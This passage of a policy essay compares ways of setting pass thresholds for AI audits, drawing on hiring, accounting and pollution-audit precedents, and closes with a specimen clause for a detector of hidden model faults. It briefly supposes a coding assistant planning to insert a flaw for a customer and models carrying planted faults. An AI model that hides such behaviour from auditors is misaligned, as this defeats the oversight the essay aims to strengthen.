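Illinois took its wording on thresholds almost unchanged from the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), which has no audit requirement. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes California's approach as trusting companies to design their own risk practices while government bodies verify their claims. That makes sense where companies have most of the expertise. But an auditor can verify that a developer stayed below its threshold without assessing whether the threshold was a good one.

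California added two laws about auditors in September 2026. Under one of them, SB 813, a state agency will designate "independent verification organizations" by 2028, though developers don't have to hire them. According to the final text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), applicants must submit the benchmarks, metrics and methods they propose to use, so two organizations could measure the same model in different ways.

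Earlier drafts were more ambitious. One would have had a state commission write the standards for assessing models. A California State Assembly analysis describes two levels, a minimum based on legal requirements and an "advanced safety" level for systems that go well beyond it. Under a still earlier draft, recorded in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), if someone sued over harm caused by a certified model, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the plaintiff proved otherwise. In the final law, an audit is only "relevant to, but not conclusive of" such a case. Reducing the legal benefit of passing probably makes the audits more honest, because developers will try harder to game a test when passing it is worth more.

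The other law, AB 1405, bars anyone from selling audits of compliance with state AI law after 2028 without registering. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) describes two provisions that would help someone judge a cutoff. An auditor must file the basis for any claim that its methods are accurate, and each report must describe what the audit didn't assess and what access the auditor lacked. An auditor could satisfy the first provision with a calibration table, but the law doesn't require one. At a hearing summarised by Citizen Portal, Laura Bennett of the California Chamber of Commerce called the bill premature. She said that AI auditing lacks objective standards and that a registry without them would create distrust. She had a point about the standards, though registration at least creates a record of what each auditor claims.

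Virginia has not yet adopted a rule. HB 797, in the Virginia General Assembly's *2026 Virginia Uncodified Acts* (2026), directed a legislative commission to study whether to create a system of outside verification. The commission had to consider, among other things, whether "identifiable and measurable metrics" of risk are available. Its report was due on 1 November 2026.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary, and developers can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories write their own criteria for acceptable risk, but under tighter conditions than in the American laws. They must define and justify measurable tiers of risk, based mainly on what a model can do. They must also leave a safety margin for errors in the assessment, such as a test that fails to reveal an ability the model has. If a model scored just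 below the limit its developer had set, the developer would have to explain why the gap was wide enough.

The US federal government has relied on promises from AI companies. In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX's xAI signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) describes it as a four-point plan focused on internal controls and independent audits. President Trump told reporters that the companies were "going to be policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*).

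The accord had no dates until December, when the companies accepted the deadlines listed in Stan (2026), *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By 31 December 2026, each company will form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, each will have "minimum internal standards" for those controls. The auditors will therefore start work up to a month before there are any standards to audit against. Each company will write its own standards, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

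More rules are likely. Justine Gluck, a policy analyst quoted by MLex (2026), expects 2027 to be "the year of the AI audit". If one of the new rules contains a number, other legislators may well copy it, as Illinois copied California's wording. The history of two older audit numbers gives some idea of what would happen next.

### The four-fifths rule

Suppose a hiring test passes 50% of men and 35% of women. The ratio of the two rates is 0.70. Under the four-fifths rule, a ratio below 0.80 counts as evidence that the test disadvantages women.

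A panel convened by California's fair employment commission first published the rule in 1972. Dan Biddle's *Adverse Impact and Test Validation* (2005) attributes it to two compromises. The panel wanted a significance test, but the officials who would enforce the rule couldn't practically calculate one, so it used a ratio instead. Some members favoured a ratio of 70% and others 90%, so they settled on 80%. Four federal agencies adopted the 80% threshold in their *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* in 1978.

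The ratio doesn't account for sample size, so the rule can be too strict with small samples and too lenient with large ones. Suppose 20 men and 20 women apply to a fair employer, and each has a 50% chance of being hired. One sex's hiring rate will fall below four-fifths of the other's about 46% of the time by chance. But an employer that hires 5,000 of 10,000 men and 4,100 of 10,000 women passes with a ratio of 0.82, even though the gap is almost 13 standard deviations and can't be due to chance.

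A ratio of success rates can also hide a big difference in failure rates. A safety filter that blocks 99% of dangerous requests in English and 95% in Welsh (invented figures) has a high ratio of 0.96, but it lets through five times the share of dangerous requests in Welsh.

The guidelines account for sample size. They treat a small difference as evidence if it is both statistically and practically significant, while a large difference may not count if the numbers are small. The US Supreme Court had suggested a different test in *Castaneda v. Partida* (1977), a jury selection case, saying that a gap of more than "two or three standard deviations" would make a social scientist doubt that it was due to chance. That is close to the limit Fisher had found convenient in 1925.

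A significance test used alone flags trivial differences when the sample is big enough. With 100,000 applicants of each sex, hiring rates of 50% and 49% are 4.5 standard deviations apart, although the ratio of the two rates is 0.98. A better rule would flag a gap only if it is both large enough to matter and too large to attribute to chance, and would give no verdict on very small samples.

### A ratio with no pass mark

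New York City's Local Law 144 requires bias audits but sets no pass threshold. Under the law, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, employers that use automated tools to screen candidates must get an independent audit every year and publish the results. The main result is the same ratio that the four-fifths rule uses, but the law does not stop an employer with a ratio of 0.5 from continuing to use the tool.

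This avoids the faults of the 80% line and in principle lets applicants, journalists and regulators draw their own conclusions, but they have had few audit reports to read. In *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), student investigators checked 391 employers and found reports from only 18. Outsiders couldn't tell how many of the rest were breaking the law, because it applies only to tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement, and each employer decides whether its tool does. Employers with embarrassing ratios therefore have a reason to decide that their tools aren't covered.

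Enforcement was weak as well. The New York State Comptroller reported in December 2025 that the city's enforcement agency had looked at 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's own auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. Few employers published any scores, so New York's experience is poor evidence about whether publishing them changes behaviour, though it is better evidence that a disclosure rule needs a clear test of who has to disclose.

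### Five per cent in accounting

Financial auditors look for misstatements that are "material", meaning roughly that a reasonable investor would care about them. Many came to rely on a rule of thumb that an error of less than 5% (usually of profit) is immaterial.

In a 1998 speech, Arthur Levitt, the chairman of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), complained that some companies deliberately recorded errors below a percentage ceiling and then defended them as too small to matter. The SEC's staff responded to the practice in August 1999 with *Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 99*. They did not object to using 5% as a first step in assessing an error, but said that relying exclusively on a percentage had no basis in accounting standards or the law.

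The bulletin lists circumstances that can make a small error material, including when it hides a failure to meet analysts' forecasts, turns a loss into a profit, or increases managers' pay. For example, if analysts expect a profit of $100 million and the company made $98.5 million, an overstatement of $2 million is only about 2% of profit, but it makes the company appear to have beaten the forecast.

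The bulletin kept the 5% threshold but ended the automatic pass for errors below it, which now get a second look. Errors above 5% still get attention. Similarly, an aircraft that meets aviation's one-in-a-billion target can still fail for other reasons. An AI auditor could adopt the same approach. No sensible auditor would pass the coding assistant if one transcript showed it planning to insert a flaw for a particular customer, even if it scored 0.45 against a cutoff of 0.5.

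The Illinois act requires auditors to report "material deviations", but they have no percentage to start from and no list of aggravating circumstances. The act also tells them to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", which barely exist for AI.

### Who pays the auditor

The best argument for fixed thresholds is that the quality of this kind of judgement depends on the auditor, and developers will usually choose and pay their auditors.

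The strongest evidence comes from pollution audits. In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo et al., 2013) compared plants under this system with plants under a reformed one. Under the existing system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in smoke, but independent measurements put the share at 59%. Many of the reported readings were just below the limit.

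In the reformed system, the researchers assigned auditors to plants at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had a second team repeat some of the measurements. Later they added a bonus for accuracy. Auditors became 80% less likely to report a false pass, and the plants reduced their pollution. Since the researchers made these changes together, the experiment can't show which mattered most.

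The result supports fixed limits less than it first appears to, because Gujarat had one all along and the auditors, who couldn't change it, misreported their measurements instead. The limit did make their reports checkable, since a second team could measure the same chimney and compare the readings. A second team couldn't have checked a judgement that a plant was "adequately clean" in the same way. So a rule with a fixed limit also needs somebody to repeat a sample of the tests.

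The American laws adopt only part of the Gujarat reform. Illinois's act and SB 813 forbid fees that depend on the audit's result. AB 1405 also bars auditors from assessing their own work or negotiating for a job with the company during the audit. An earlier draft would have stopped them from taking a job there for a year afterwards. But under the Illinois act, the developer still picks its auditor every year, so a fixed fee doesn't remove the auditor's fear of losing the next contract.

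A rule that covers only fees would miss other ways an auditor can depend on a developer. *California is deciding who may verify AI*, an article on the California State Senate's website, reports that METR used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI to investigate an incident in which OpenAI's models attacked the company Hugging Face. METR could hardly have done the work without the credits, and there is no sign that they influenced its findings.

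Auditors have asked for stricter rules. In *I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026), one argues that a credible market would protect auditors who do the work properly from being undercut by those who don't. In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) asks who audits the AI auditors. Both have an interest in the answer, and Desai's firm sells accredited AI assurance. But the worry about undercutting is reasonable, since 30 test runs cost less than 300 and a developer who only wants a certificate has no reason to pay for the other 270. A minimum sample size in the rule would stop auditors from undercutting each other by running too few tests.

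The best argument for judgement is that fixed thresholds quickly become outdated. Illinois passed its act in 2026, and the first audits will begin in 2028. Models can go from always failing a test to often passing it in less time than that, as they did with the simulated network attack on which Anterola and colleagues based their cutoff. A test score written into the Illinois act could easily have become useless before anyone applied it. The act's compute threshold is already becoming outdated, because developers can now train frontier models with fewer than 10^26 operations.

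These two arguments can be reconciled, because an auditor who depends on the developer is likely to be biased towards passing models that should fail. A rule can therefore let her fail a model that meets the threshold, if she gives written reasons, but not pass one that misses it. Her judgement can then make up for a threshold that has become too lenient, and the threshold limits what the developer can pressure her into. An overcautious auditor could still hold up a sound model, so the developer would need some way to appeal.

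### Four designs

A rule-maker has four main options for where the number comes from.

| Design | Example | Who bears the error if the number is bad | How people evade it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed number in law | 10^26 operations | The public if it is too lenient, sound developers if too strict, until the law changes | Choosing how to measure, and finishing just on the right side |
| A number from a standards body, revised on schedule | The commission in the dropped draft of SB 813 | The same people, but only until the next revision | Lobbying the committee |
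| The developer's own number, checked by an auditor | Illinois SB 315, the EU code | Mostly the public | Setting a loose or vague number, or changing it |
| A published score with no pass mark | New York's Local Law 144 | Whoever has to interpret the score | Claiming not to be covered, or choosing flattering test data |

A threshold fixed in law is the easiest kind to enforce but the hardest to correct. The four-fifths rule kept its 80% threshold for decades after a committee chose it as a compromise between 70% and 90%, even though its statistical faults were well known. A legislature can reduce this problem by limiting the statute to things that change slowly, such as who must be audited and how often.

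A standards body can correct its mistakes sooner. If it revises a cutoff every year and each revision takes six months, the evidence behind the cutoff should never be much more than 18 months old. But the people who know enough to sit on its committees often work for the companies it regulates. SB 813 explicitly requires its working groups to include engineers from competing AI companies as well as safety experts. Competitors may monitor each other, but they also share an interest in a cutoff they can all pass.

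Letting developers set their own thresholds draws on the knowledge of the people who know the model best, and different models may well need different tests. But the auditor then checks only whether the developer met its thresholds, not whether they are adequate. The EU code partly fixes this by requiring developers to justify their criteria and include a safety margin. A rule could also require the auditor to report whether the justification would persuade someone with no stake in the release. Without a check like this, the approach rewards developers for setting lenient thresholds.

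Publishing scores doesn't commit anyone to a cutoff that may be wrong, and it gives rule-makers data they can use later. Scores collected before a cutoff exists are especially useful because nobody yet has a reason to aim for a particular value. If a body sets a cutoff at 0.5 and scores bunch just below it a year later, the body can compare them with the earlier scores. For a new metric, it therefore seems best to require publication for a year or two before setting a cutoff. If the danger may arrive before then, even a rough cutoff is better than none.

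### A specimen clause

The clause below is for the hidden-behaviour detector and assumes that a statute requires the audit and a standards body sets the pass threshold. The detector and all the figures are invented.

> 1. The regulator chooses the auditor. The developer pays the regulator a fixed fee, whatever the result.
> 2. The auditor runs the detector 16 times on the version of the model intended for release, using prompts that the developer has not seen, and averages the scores. If fewer than 16 runs are completed, there is no verdict. The auditor reports every run.
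> 3. The cutoff is 0.5. A model passes if its average is below 0.475 and fails if it is above 0.525.
> 4. If the average is from 0.475 to 0.525, the auditor runs the detector another 48 times, and the model passes only if the average of all 64 runs is below 0.5. There is no third round.
> 5. The cutoff is based on tests of 100 models, each with a different planted fault, and 100 clean models with a similar amount of harmless training, all scored as in paragraph 2. At 0.5 the detector flagged 80 of the faulty models (95% interval 71% to 87%) and 15 of the clean ones (9% to 23%). No later calibration may use fewer models.
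> 6. The cutoff assumes that 5% of audited models have a hidden fault and that one false pass is as bad as 20 false alarms.
> 7. The developer may not release a model that fails until a second auditor has investigated it without using the detector. A modified model starts again at paragraph 2, and its report lists all earlier attempts.
> 8. The auditor may fail a model that scores below the cutoff, giving written reasons, but may not pass one that fails under paragraph 3 or 4.
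> 9. The cutoff expires 12 months after calibration, or earlier if the detector changes. It does not apply to a model whose developer used the detector in training. Where no valid cutoff applies, no model can pass under this clause.

The margin in paragraph 3 comes from the detector's noise. Scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 0.05, so an average of 16 runs has a standard deviation of 0.05/√16 = 0.0125, and the margin of 0.025 is twice that. A model that averages 0.56 could pass a single run by luck, but would almost never pass under this clause. Some borderline models will still get the wrong verdict, but these mistakes do little harm on average because the expected losses from passing and failing a model are roughly equal at the cutoff.

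Paragraph 7 doesn't ban a model that fails, because if 5% of models have the fault, only about 40 of every 183 that score above 0.5 would have it. The public report should make clear that a fail under this clause is a reason to investigate, not proof that the model has the fault.

The consequence in paragraph 7 and the relative harms in paragraph 6 depend on each other. A ratio of 20 is plausible if a false alarm means a few weeks' delay. If a legislator later replaced the investigation with a ban, each false alarm would do much more harm, and the ratio might fall to 5. According to the error table, the best cutoff would then be 0.7. Anyone who amends one paragraph therefore has to reconsider the other, which is easy to overlook if the rule gives a cutoff without the harms used to set it.

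A developer who thinks the clause is unfair can see which figure to dispute. It might argue that 5% is too high for models like its own and offer the results of past audits. Critics who think the clause is too lenient would probably attack paragraph 5 for relying on planted faults. If the detector did much worse on natural faults, the body might need a different detector, not just a different number.

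Paragraph 9 makes the audit stricter when the cutoff lapses, which gives developers a reason to help pay for the next calibration. If a lapsed cutoff let every model through, they would gain from delaying it. But a slow committee could block sound models through no fault of their developers. To reduce that risk, the rule could let the regulator extend the old cutoff once, for 60 days, if it publishes its reasons.
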